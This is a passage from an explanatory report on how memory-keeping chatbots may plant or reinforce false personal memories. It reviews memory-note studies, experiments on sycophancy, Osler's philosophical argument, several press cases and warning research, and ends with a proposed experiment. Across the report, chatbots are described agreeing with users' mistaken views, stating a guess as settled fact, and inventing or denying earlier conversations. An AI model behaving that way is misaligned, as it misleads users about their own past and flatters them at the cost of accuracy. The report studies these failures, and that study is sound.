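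Ruth could find the idea more convincing if she mistakes it for her own. If she thinks she reached the explanation herself and later sees the chatbot offer it again, she may take this as independent confirmation, even though the idea came from the chatbot both times.

The opposite error could mislead her just as much. In a University of Bayreuth press release, Zindulka notes that people who credit their own ideas to an AI may underestimate their abilities. If the idea is an interpretation, they may also overestimate the evidence for it. If Ruth had suggested the link to the lake herself and the chatbot had turned it into a confident paragraph, she might later tell her sister that an AI had worked it out, making her own guess sound like an outside opinion.

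## What is known about long-term use and people's own past?

Most of the experiments with chatbots lasted one or two sittings, and the researchers knew what the participants had seen. Ruth talks to the same chatbot for months about an afternoon that only her family witnessed, so it can't check what she says about it. The idea that her father left comes back in different words each time, depending on whether she has been writing about her husband, her work or a missed train. The system also keeps notes about her between conversations.

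### Notes that users didn't ask for

AI companies call this feature memory. The system picks out facts that might be useful later, saves them as short notes, and adds them to the text the chatbot works from in new conversations. Users can read and delete the notes, or ask the chatbot to save something, but they rarely ask.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved on 65 people, who had obtained their records under European data protection law and donated them. About half of the notes recorded something psychological, such as a wish, a feeling or a belief. Only 84 (4%) followed a message with a request such as "remember" or "store". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's notes.

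Most of the notes matched what people had typed. The researchers used a language model as a judge, and it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings may be too low, because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded. In one weakly supported case, someone asked for bands like Nirvana and the system noted that the user likes Nirvana.

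These ratings measure how well the notes match the conversation, not the user's life. Suppose Ruth writes, "I think he left me there," a few conversations after the chatbot first suggested it. The system might save the note "User's father left her at a lake when she was seven." The judge would probably call this a paraphrase. But the note omits "I think", and it also omits that the idea came from the chatbot, since Ruth typed the words herself.

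Some weeks later, Ruth complains that her husband was late for dinner. The system adds the note to the new conversation, and the chatbot replies that waiting must be hard for someone whose father left her at the lake. On the first evening, the chatbot said that her father "may have" left. Now it mentions his leaving as a settled fact in a reply about dinner, much as a question about another car mentioned the stop sign.

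By this time, Ruth may not remember whether she or the chatbot first mentioned that her father left. She knows that the chatbot's only information about the lake came from her, so she concludes that she must have remembered him leaving and told the chatbot about it. Her reasoning is sensible, but the conclusion is wrong because the chatbot suggested it. Knowing that the chatbot wasn't at the lake should protect her from trusting its suggestions, but here it makes her more likely to mistake one for her own memory.

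Ruth then replies that he had his grey coat on, and the system saves that too. Dash and colleagues found some evidence that earlier notes influence later ones. On average, 47% of the words in a note also appeared in the message that triggered it, and 84% appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier notes. This evidence is weak because comparing a note with more text can only increase the overlap.

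Ruth's loop is a conjecture that combines parts researchers have studied separately. Dash and colleagues examined what the system saved, but they didn't look for notes that credited users with the chatbot's own suggestions or ask users what they remembered.

### Why notes make a chatbot more agreeable

Stored notes also affect how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) started with 598 questions about science, medicine and everyday morality with accepted answers. For each question, one language model played a user who argued for a mistaken view, and another played an assistant who politely corrected it.

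The researchers then put the original question to five models. Each model answered it with no background, with the whole earlier conversation, or with only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had taken from that conversation. They measured sycophancy as how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had got right with no background. The table gives the results for the moral questions.

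| Model | Whole conversation | Notes from Mem0 | Notes from MemOS | Notes from Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

Every model gave in more often when it had the notes than when it had the whole conversation. The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, where the models switched on 1.5% to 5.7% of questions with the whole conversation and 2.8% to 14.4% with the notes. In one of those comparisons, the notes did no harm.

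Bensal and colleagues mainly blame how the systems condense a conversation, keeping the user's claim and dropping the correction. In one conversation, a simulated mother argued that she could put off changing a diaper if the baby wasn't crying. She conceded that prompt changes matter for the baby's skin, but the saved note contained only her view that waiting was fine. Given that note, the model switched to the wrong answer.

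The researchers tested this explanation in several ways. With Mem0, the models went along with the user about as often when the assistant had supported the user's mistaken view (43.7% of the moral questions) as when it had firmly disputed it (42.1%). With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant wrote, the assistant's objections lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with a summary that kept both sides of the conversation, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, even though the summary was about as condensed as typical notes.

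Models also gave in more often when the researchers presented the complete conversation as memories about the user (21.4%) than when they presented it plainly (12.6%), so lost text isn't the whole explanation. Calling something a memory seems to make a model give it more weight.

So the chatbot's "may have" is the kind of detail that such notes lose, because the chatbot wrote it, not Ruth. A retraction from her would have a better chance of surviving. If her sister told her about the jetty and she passed this on to the chatbot, the notes might well change. Notes can also improve answers. When the simulated user was right about a moral question, models that had been wrong usually adopted the correct answer.

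The simulated users argued about opinions and facts, not about their childhoods. The effect was small on scientific questions, which suggests that a note influences a model less when the model can produce the correct answer without it. A model has no other information about where Ruth's father was, so a note about him may influence it more.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations between 38 American college students and the researchers' chatbot. Over two weeks, the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a profile, then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts. The conflicts were adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even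 hint that the person asking had done anything wrong.

Without any background, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave agreeable replies 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. Adding a student's profile raised these rates by about 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, while adding the student's full conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profiles.

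The conflicts weren't the students' own, so the profiles probably didn't contain opinions about them. The models seem to have become more agreeable in general once they had a description of the person. Ruth's chatbot might therefore agree with her about the lake partly because it has notes about her job and her marriage.

Newer models have since appeared, and GPT-5.1's result suggests that the problem isn't inevitable, although in the other experiment GPT-5.2 gave in more when it had notes. Both teams measured what chatbots wrote, so their results don't show whether a more agreeable chatbot leaves its users with more false memories. The best evidence on that is still the work on confirmatory feedback.

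### Osler's argument that people hallucinate with AI

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people who routinely use a chatbot to remember, plan and make sense of their lives can come to "hallucinate with" it. She thinks it is too simple to describe a chatbot's false statements as errors that it passes on to people.

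Osler starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Her main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease whom the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined in 1998. Otto writes down a museum's address in a notebook he always carries, and looks it up when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what other people's brains do for them. Osler treats this as a matter of degree. A tool is more a part of people's thinking the more they rely on it, trust it, have it at hand and have adapted it to themselves, and a chatbot with stored notes does well on all four.

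The AI may introduce errors. Osler imagines Otto relying on a chatbot to list his favorite places in New York. The list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, and Otto searches Manhattan for it. Osler suggests that Otto might seem to remember having been there if the chatbot also showed him a generated picture of himself at the museum.

The error may also start with the user, and the AI may build on it. Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had told a companion chatbot named Sarai that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed and that he was well trained. Psychiatrists judged that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler also discusses Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness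 but came to believe, through conversations with ChatGPT, that he was trapped in a false reality.

According to Osler, a chatbot differs from a notebook because it also seems like a companion. When a couple recall a holiday together, each makes the other feel that this is how things were. A chatbot can give a user the same feeling, but it starts from the user's own account. It can therefore seem to agree with Ruth's mistake, whereas a notebook can only record it.

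An analysis like this can show how such errors are possible and which cases to distinguish. The distinction between errors that the AI introduces and errors that it only supports is useful, and Ruth's case contains both, since the chatbot suggested the departure and later confirmed it. But the analysis can't show how often this happens or whether a chatbot changed the outcome in a given case. The court record documents what Chail and Sarai wrote, but not what he would have done without the chatbot. Osler calls it speculative to suggest that it helped turn his beliefs into action.

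Osler's evidence about memory is thinner than her evidence about belief. Chail and Torres held false beliefs about themselves and the world, but nothing in her account shows that either had a false memory. Otto, whose memory is distorted, is imaginary. He would misattribute the source of a memory only if the picture convinced him that he remembered a visit. When he reads about the museum on his phone, he knows where he got the address.

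Osler doubts that better chatbots will solve the problem. Companies could make them less sycophantic, but a chatbot would still depend on what users tell it about their lives. In the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, a press release about the paper, she adds that these systems can't tell when to go along with a user and when to push back. She is right that no improvement would let Ruth's chatbot find out where her father was, but it could have declined to guess.

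### Cases in which a chatbot may have changed a memory

The reported case closest to Ruth's is also one of the worst documented. Press reports from 2025 describe a man who credited AI with bringing back a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him when he was a toddler. If the chatbot suggested the babysitter, this would be a serious example of a suggested memory. But the man may have raised the subject himself, and the reports don't establish whether anything like it happened. Even if it did, he was probably too young to remember it, though his family may have told him about it. Surveys of people who recovered memories in therapy also leave it unclear whether the therapist or the patient raised the subject first. Chatbot users usually have a transcript that could show this, so a case like this could be investigated far better than one from therapy.

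City AM's *I'm an AI expert, so how did I get gaslit by ChatGPT?* is a first-hand account of a couple who began to doubt their own experience when ChatGPT questioned their version of events. They were preparing an email to their son's teacher. The writer, who works with AI, describes this as AI changing people's memories, but it sounds more like a loss of confidence in an accurate memory, since the couple didn't report remembering anything new. It is also one person's account of one conversation.

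Other cases are better documented but aren't about memory. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) quotes transcripts in which ChatGPT admitted that it had twice led a woman to expect a soulmate who never came. Her false belief was about the future. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco, reported in a medical journal a case of new-onset psychosis during chatbot use. The same case seems to appear in Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), in which a 26-year-old woman became convinced that she could bring back her dead brother through a digital version he had left behind. Her delusion was about what he had left her, but it wasn't a recollection.

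Two cases involve stored notes or earlier chats. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues summarize press reports about "James", who came to believe over twelve weeks of using ChatGPT that he had a mission to save the world. During that time, OpenAI introduced a feature that let ChatGPT refer to earlier conversations, and James noticed it. The other case is a lawsuit by the family of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man who died by suicide. According to Futurism's *Mirror Mirror*, the family alleges that GPT-4o stored information about him "in order to create deeper intimacy". In logs of his last conversation, it refers to earlier talks about his childhood. Gordon's case is the best evidence here that a chatbot brings up personal history in an emotional conversation, as Ruth's chatbot does, but nobody claims that GPT-4o altered what he remembered.

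Journalists and families choose the alarming cases to report, so these cases can't show how common such problems are. Combining them doesn't remove this weakness. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin published a review of AI and delusions in *Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026, which was based on media reports, according to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that there isn't enough research to tell whether chatbots cause new delusions or bring out existing tendencies.

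### Trials that lasted for days or months

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following ordinary users over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships, including how to set boundaries and repair a strained relationship, for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that kept no information between sessions, one that received a summary of the earlier sessions, or one that received a profile based on a questionnaire.

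People's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their views of its competence and usefulness changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalization. Personalization did affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same survey questions day after day.

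The researchers also noticed in a pilot study that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. Before the full trial, they changed its instructions to prevent this. Someone like Ruth, who is already upset about her father, might be more affected by a chatbot without those instructions.

Akbulut and colleagues set out to study closeness to the AI, overreliance on its suggestions, self-disclosure, comfort with seeking its advice, and regret about having shared information, but not memory for one's own past. They describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which access to previous conversations had no effect on users' social and emotional health but made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. That could matter for Ruth, since people tend to rely more on partners they regard as like-minded.

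*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed a much smaller group for longer. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people, 37 of them women, wrote about their daily lives to an AI diary companion called Luke, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini. They completed 1,872 sessions and rated their satisfaction with each. The researchers randomly varied how much of the earlier conversations Luke could draw on. More access raised Luke's accuracy on direct questions about the past from 19.7% to 70.1%, but didn't make people more satisfied.

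In the diary study, Sumida and colleagues found 66 remarks in which a chatbot brought up the past on its own, about one in every 28 sessions. Most were accurate, and users usually carried on with what they wanted to discuss. Ruth's chatbot might therefore explicitly mention her father less often than the lake story implies. But notes can influence a reply that doesn't mention them, and Ruth keeps returning to the subject herself.

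Luke was less reliable when users referred to an earlier conversation. When researchers replayed 72 of these moments with the full history available to the model, it invented details of earlier conversations in 23.6% of its replies. In the real sessions, it could also deny past conversations, as when one user asked whether it remembered their discussion of Brittany and it replied that they hadn't talked about Brittany yet. Ruth's chatbot could make either error, "recalling" a description of her father's face that she never gave or denying that it had ever suggested he left.

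Sumida and colleagues studied how well the chatbot remembered and how satisfied its users were, but not what the users remembered. Before each session, users could read AI-written summaries of their earlier conversations, which could affect their own memories. Someone who wrote that a family dinner had been tense might later read that she had enjoyed an evening with her family, and might read it again a month later. The satisfaction ratings can't show whether the summary changed her memory of the dinner, but comparing that memory with what she first wrote would.

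## Do warnings, labels or records prevent these errors?

A person can catch errors in her memory of a dinner by comparing it with what she wrote that night. Eyewitnesses rarely have such a record, so psychologists have mostly tested the simpler remedy of warning people that they may have received false information.

A warning given before people encounter misinformation lets them look out for errors as they read or listen. Higham, Blank and Luna (2017) report in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence* that such warnings have generally been very effective. *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (Tufts Now, 2020) describes a study in which advance warnings also reduced errors when witnesses took repeated memory tests. But outside the laboratory, nobody usually knows in advance who will mislead a witness.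 Warning the witness afterwards is more practical, though by then the false detail is already in her memory.

### Warnings that come afterwards

Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 papers in which people received a warning just before the memory test. The table gives averages from experiments that compared warned and unwarned people.

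| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the original detail, without misinformation | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Right about the original detail, after misinformation | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Accepted the false detail, without misinformation | 17.7% | 19.5% |
| Accepted the false detail, after misinformation | 42.3% | 28.5% |

Misinformation lowered the share of correct answers by about 23 percentage points without a warning and by about 8 points with one, so just over a third of the effect remained. Acceptance of false details showed nearly the same pattern.

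Blank and Launay also give a figure of 43%, which is the odds ratio with a warning (1.47) divided by the odds ratio without one (3.40). Each odds ratio is the odds of a right answer without misinformation divided by the odds with it. An odds ratio of 1 means misinformation had no effect, so even a perfect warning would have left 29% by this measure. The percentage points are easier to interpret.

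Warnings did little harm to accurate memories. People who hadn't received misinformation scored about three points lower after a warning, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But some experiments have found a "tainted truth effect", in which warned people start to doubt things they remember correctly.

It is less clear whether the warnings corrected source errors or only made people stop trusting the account, and Blank and Launay couldn't tell which. Most of the papers tested people within 15 minutes of the misinformation, and few waited a week or more. Ruth would get her warning months later, when she would remember less.

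### Which warnings work

Warnings worked best when they explained why the misinformation was there. In three of the papers, researchers told people before the test that they had planted false details and explained the purpose of the experiment. No reliable misinformation effect remained, although a stricter analysis made the advantage over other warnings less certain. Discrediting the source worked no better than other methods. In one case, people were told that the account of an accident came from the driver, who was defending herself in court.

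Fuller warnings may also help when the misinformation comes from another witness. In *Protecting against misinformation*, pairs of people looked at the same screen but saw different versions of a crime, then misled each other by answering questions about it. An extended warning eliminated memory conformity, while two other methods only reduced it.

A warning may work better if it names the false detail. In 1993, Daniel Wright told participants that the woman in the slides had not eaten cereal with her breakfast, and the misinformation effect almost disappeared. Across the pooled papers, more specific warnings weren't reliably better than vague ones, but only two papers had named the false details, so this was a weak test.

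Higham and colleagues tested whether the specificity of a warning matters. They showed 48 students 15 slides of a staged murder, each followed by a short description with one false detail, such as a bungalow in place of a two-storey house. Ten minutes later, all the students read a warning that some details in the descriptions were wrong, then answered 30 questions with two options each. For half of the students, the researchers printed the 15 questions affected by misinformation in red and the others in green. The colours showed these students which questions to be careful with, but not which answers were false.

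Students who received the general warning still showed a clear misinformation effect, and they were more confident in their wrong answers when they had been misled. The colored questions removed both effects. A second experiment with 44 students had similar results. These students had to write their own answers, so they couldn't do well just by switching to the other option on the red questions.

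Higham and colleagues explain this by how people reason when only one answer comes to mind. Someone who remembers both a house and a bungalow knows that something is wrong and considers where each memory came from. With only the bungalow in mind, the same person may take the lack of a competing memory as a sign that they weren't misled on that question. The students noticed only 38% of the contradictions. Those who had received just the general warning did worse than chance on the contradictions they missed, and were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

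Ruth is like the student who remembers only the bungalow. When someone asks where her father was, she has only one answer, and it comes with a picture. If she never noticed him on the jetty, no other answer will occur to her.

The on-screen line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes is the weakest kind of general warning, because it mentions only a possibility and doesn't say where the mistakes are. The robot that said in advance it was unsure didn't prevent false memories either. A line explaining that the chatbot knows only what Ruth types about her childhood, and fills gaps with plausible guesses, would be closer to the explanations that worked. But those explanations revealed a deliberate deception by researchers, and Ruth would have to apply hers to a guess that may have been right.

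### Distrusting AI doesn't stop it from influencing people

Labeling the traffic summaries as AI-written made no difference, although such labels are meant to make readers more careful. The study of product summaries suggests a reason.

In *First Impressions*, 278 American adults judged four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as if buying them for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four user reviews, and once more after reading the other. Each summary had a positive and a negative version. The change in a participant's ratings after each text measured its influence, and participants also ranked the texts by helpfulness.

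Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28% of cases. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Many participants were already sceptical, so a label urging scepticism would have added little.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. They also asked people to rank the texts rather than rate them, so someone who put the summary last may still have found it useful. People's rankings matched the text that had influenced them more in about two-thirds of cases, and when the summary and the reviews disagreed, people leaned towards the reviews.

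The experiment's clearest finding was that the summaries had much more influence when people read them before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. This is a reason to consult one's own memory, or a relative, before asking a chatbot.

### Asking people where a memory came from

A source test, which asks people where a memory came from, can itself reduce errors because it makes them check a source they would otherwise take for granted. It eliminated the misinformation effect in Lindsay and Johnson's study, but Zaragoza and Lane still found source errors, so the test helps only if people remember enough to answer it.

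In 2021, the psychologist Aileen Oeberst and her colleagues applied the same idea to false childhood memories. Funk reports in *Scientists can implant false memories — and reverse them* that the parents of 52 young adults supplied true events from their children's lives and plausible ones that hadn't happened. The researchers then suggested both kinds of event over three interviews. According to Greene and colleagues, some participants faced little pressure beyond hearing that their parents had described the events. Others had to imagine the scenes, and were encouraged for every detail and told to try harder.

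By the third interview, the rate of false memories was 27% with little pressure and 56% with a lot. The researchers then reminded participants that what feels like a memory can come from a photograph or a family story. Later, a new interviewer explained that repeated requests to remember something can create a false memory. Nobody told participants which events were false. The rates fell to 15% and 23%, close to their levels after the first interview, and participants' true memories declined much less.

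Loftus, who wasn't involved, pointed out that the interviewer doesn't need to know the truth to use these methods, so they suit Ruth, whose sister might not remember the jetty either. But the reminders may not explain the whole drop. The interviewers had also stopped pressing for details, and participants may have been franker with a new person. A year later the rate was only 5%, but by then the researchers had told everyone the truth.

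The reminders also reduced false memories more than false beliefs. Right after them, about 60% of the participants who had been under heavy pressure still accepted that the event had happened. In the shop study by Greene and colleagues, telling people the truth outright had roughly the reverse effect. Someone who realizes that her mental picture came from a family story can still believe the story, and someone who learns that the story is false may still have the picture, so Ruth might need both the reminder and the truth.

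### When the suggestion seems to be one's own

A later attempt to do the same with training failed. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) asked mostly Belgian students which of 20 events had happened to them as children. A week later, they told each student that she had said yes to five of these events, although she had said no to one of the five, such as losing her swimming trunks in a pool. After imagining the events, 54 of the 294 students (18.4%) accepted the false one. Most only believed it had happened, but ten said they remembered it.

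The next day, half of the students who returned watched a video about false memories and the sources of memories. They then did three exercises, with feedback, in which they had to separate what they had seen from what they had heard or imagined. The others learned about musical instruments and played Tetris. Among the trained students, 25.5% accepted the false event, compared with 25.2% of the others.

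Bücken and colleagues suggest that there may have been too many exercises, or that the exercises may have been too easy, which could have made students overconfident. Their other explanation, which matters more for chatbots, is that the false suggestion seemed to come from the students themselves, so thinking about who else might have suggested it didn't help. Very few students had a false memory to begin with, so the experiment is better evidence that the training didn't change beliefs than that it can't undo false memories.

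Training has modestly reduced errors when the suggestion came from an outside source. In two experiments that Bücken and colleagues summarize, people who watched a video about memory errors answered 64% and 62% of the misleading questions correctly, compared with 59% and 56% for people who didn't watch it. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* reports that such instructions also made people less overconfident.

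Ruth's case could change from one kind to the other once the chatbot records its own suggestion as hers. She would then be in the same position as the Belgian students, and asking her to think about her sources could lead her to the wrong answer.

### Writing down one's own account first

A record made before the conversation would help with that. Police sometimes ask witnesses to write an account soon after an event, before they talk to anyone. Horry et al. (2020) pooled the research on one such form and note that witnesses who use it typically report more correct details but also more wrong ones. Witnesses who gave ChatCharlie an early account also remembered more a week later.

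Neither finding means that writing an early account protects people from later suggestions, and it might make them more susceptible. Higham and colleagues describe a 2013 study by the psychologists Jason Chan and Jessica LaPaglia, in which misinformation damaged people's memory of an event only if they had recalled it shortly before. The proposed explanation is that recalling a memory makes it briefly open to change, though other researchers dispute this.

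The written account doesn't change, however, so Ruth could compare her later memory with it. If she had written on the first evening that she remembered shouting, wet towels and the drive home, but not where her father was, the admission that she didn't remember where he was would be the most useful part. People who write down memories tend to leave out what they can't remember, and the chatbot's suggestion filled one of those gaps.

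### Transcripts and marked text

If Ruth opened the first conversation, she would see that she had said she wasn't sure just before the chatbot wrote that her father may have left. She could learn from the transcript who first said he walked away, though not where he was. This would be the kind of specific warning that worked in Higham and colleagues' study, and nobody would need to know the truth to provide it.

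But she would have to open the right conversation. If she searched her chats for the lake, she might find a later one, in which she mentions her father leaving and the chatbot agrees. That transcript would be accurate but would still mislead her about the source. Reading it would also expose her to the suggestion again, and repetition makes statements seem truer. The risk should be lower if she is checking who said what than if she is rereading the conversations for comfort. The chatbot experiments described so far didn't test whether rereading a transcript corrects people's source memory or strengthens the suggestion.

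A chatbot's notes could also record who first made each claim. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, summaries that kept both sides of a conversation made models less sycophantic, but any effect on users' memories is speculative.

Writing tools could similarly mark which text came from an AI, though the memory experiments described here haven't tested this either. The marks should help people remember the source of wording if they notice them, but many readers of labelled AI texts apparently missed the labels. The marks would help less with ideas, because people most often lost track of a chatbot's ideas when they had written the sentences themselves, and a tool that tracks text wouldn't mark those sentences as the AI's.

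## Which studies are missing, and how would one be built?

Ruth's case combines repeated conversations, a gap of months and an event from her own past. No published experiment with AI seems to combine all three and then test whether people know where their memories came from.

Few experiments have asked people to name an AI as a source. One that did, *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), asked 101 German speakers to imagine that they were preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three of the websites had AI-written content and three had human-written content. After a short unrelated task, participants took a surprise test that mixed the statements with 42 new ones. For each statement, they had to say which website it came from or that it was new.

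Someone who forgets that a fact about volleyball came from ChatGPT may still remember that it came from an AI. She would then guess only among the three AI websites, so her mistakes would show that she remembered the kind of source. Using a model that separates memory from guessing, Metzger and colleagues estimated that participants could tell old statements from new ones 79% of the time. When participants had forgotten the website, they remembered that it was an AI one 0% of the time and that it was a human one 12% of the time. They hardly remembered the exact websites either, so the researchers caution that participants may not have paid attention to the sources. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that AI sources are harder to remember than human ones.

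### What the experiments have covered

The table covers the main studies of chatbots and of text or pictures made with AI. The third column gives the time between people's last contact with the AI material and the last memory test.

| Study and main result | Sessions with AI | Delay before last test | Material | False information | Human comparison | Source test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: a police chatbot increased errors about a robbery | 1 | 1 week | Video | Planted | None | No |
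| Pataranutaporn and colleagues: a misleading chat increased errors about an article | 1 | Same sitting | Article | Planted | None | In part |
| MIT Media Lab: edited pictures and videos increased errors about the originals | 1 | Same sitting | Pictures | Planted | None | No |
| Sim, Eiger and Kohno: a wrong summary increased errors about a road sign | 1 | Same sitting | Animated clip | Planted | Human or AI label | No |
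| Zhou and colleagues: two versions of GPT-4 led to equal scores | 1 | 1 hour | Video | None planted | None | No |
| Dando and Adam: an early account to a chatbot helped recall | 1 | 1 week | Video | None planted | Human interviewer | No |
| Zindulka and colleagues: people lost track of a chatbot's ideas | 1 | 6 days | Ideas for set problems | None planted | None | Yes |
| Metzger and colleagues: people barely remembered which websites were AI-written | 1 | Same sitting | Trivia | None planted | Human-written websites | Yes |
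| Akbulut and colleagues: repeated use made people feel closer to a chatbot | 5 | No memory test | Own relationships | None planted | None | No |
| Sumida and colleagues: notes made an AI diary more accurate but not more satisfying | About 47 | No memory test | Own daily lives | None planted | None | No |

Only two studies in this report used repeated conversations. They are also the only two about people's own lives, and neither tested what users remembered. No study tested memory more than about a week after participants used the AI. Pataranutaporn and colleagues came closest to combining planted errors with a source test, but they asked only whether each point had been in the article. Hedrih notes that the material had no personal relevance for participants.

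None of these experiments compared a misleading chatbot with a misleading person. In *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans*, a robot misled people about word lists as much as humans did, but the robot followed a script. Studies that trace a chatbot's natural errors are missing too. Zhou and colleagues let GPT-4 make its own mistakes, but didn't check whether particular mistakes reappeared in people's later answers.

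### Problems that a new study has to solve

Participants may give the answers they think the researchers want. Chan and colleagues used a cover story about how people react to crime videos, and Zindulka and colleagues asked people to guess the study's purpose before the final test. A longer study gives people more time to work out its purpose, and someone who has discussed the same afternoon with a chatbot four times will probably expect questions about it. Researchers can ask participants to guess the purpose and check whether those who guessed correctly answered differently. They can also include an answer option that lets people agree with the chatbot without claiming a memory.

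People's answers also change when researchers ask the same question twice. In imagination studies, low ratings tend to rise even for events that nobody imagined, and the control group in the robbery experiment made nearly twice as many errors after a week, without any interview. A new study should therefore test each person once and include events that nobody suggested, since any drift would affect answers about those too.

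Another problem is counting acceptance as memory. Chan and colleagues did this when they treated any answer on the yes side of their scale as a false memory. Asking people to rate recollection and belief separately would solve this.

Experiments with a chatbot instructed to mislead can show whether it is able to cause misattributed memories, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. To estimate that, we would need to know how often ordinary chatbots suggest false things about a user's past and what share of those suggestions become misattributed memories. Nobody has measured either. As an invented example, if a chatbot made one such suggestion in every 50 personal conversations, and one in ten became a misattributed memory, a user would make an average of one error in every 500 conversations. That would be rare for any one person but would add up to a lot of errors among millions of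 users.

Finally, researchers usually can't check what happened in someone's past. They can create events in a laboratory, but Brassil and colleagues report that different kinds of false memory are only very weakly correlated. Someone who wrongly remembers breaking a toothpick may be hardly more likely than anyone else to wrongly remember being left at a lake. Researchers would therefore need two studies, one using laboratory events, where they know the truth, and one about people's real pasts.

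### A laboratory study in which the truth is known

The first study could build on Goff and Roediger's method, in which people wrongly remembered performing small actions they had repeatedly imagined. In the first session, each participant goes through 36 actions, such as breaking a toothpick or stacking three coins. She performs 12, imagines performing 12 and only hears about the other 12. The researchers randomly assign the actions to the three sets, and a camera records what she does.

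She then has a 20-minute conversation each week for four weeks about the session and her everyday habits. The researchers randomly assign her to one of three conversation partners:

- an ordinary chatbot that keeps notes between conversations and has no special instructions
- the same chatbot with instructions to make planted suggestions
- a person who types in the same kind of window and makes the same planted suggestions

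The participant knows whether her partner is a person or a chatbot. In the first session, the partner also reads out the 12 actions that she only hears about, so that "the partner said it" is the right answer for those actions later.

A conversation partner doesn't have to be in the same room to distort a witness's memory. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* analyzed discussions that witnesses held online. The paper also describes an older experiment in which pairs took turns answering first, and the first person's answers strongly biased the second's. In a study of AI conversations, the participant should therefore open every conversation, as chatbot users usually do.

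The researchers pick six actions that she didn't perform, three she imagined and three she only heard about. Within each set of three, the partner never suggests that she performed the first action, suggests once that she performed the second and suggests four times that she performed the third. A suggestion could be a question such as "When you broke the toothpick, which hand did you use?" She hears ten false suggestions, mixed with many accurate remarks. The partner makes the repeated suggestions once in every conversation. It makes each single suggestion in a randomly chosen week, since one made in the last week might have more effect just because it is recent.

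The partner should talk as if the participant had performed the action only once. A study reported by Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, found that highly plausible events were much more likely to produce false beliefs, but only when people were led to think the event had happened just once. The partner can therefore repeat the claim that the participant broke a toothpick, but shouldn't suggest that she did so more than once.

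The ordinary chatbot doesn't get the list of actions or any suggestions to make. Researchers would record every unsupported claim it makes about what the participant did, to get a first estimate of how often such claims arise naturally. They could add a fourth group that has no conversations, to show whether just talking about the session helps or harms memory.

The final test is unannounced and takes place four weeks after the last conversation, about eight weeks after the first session. In a study of invented events, people came to remember a false prank as real after eight weeks but not after one, so an earlier test might miss errors. A researcher whom the participant hasn't met shows her the 36 actions and 18 new ones. For each, she chooses "I did it", "I imagined it", "the partner said it" or "new", and she can choose more than one of the first three. She then rates separately how clearly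 she remembers doing the action and how strongly she believes she did it.

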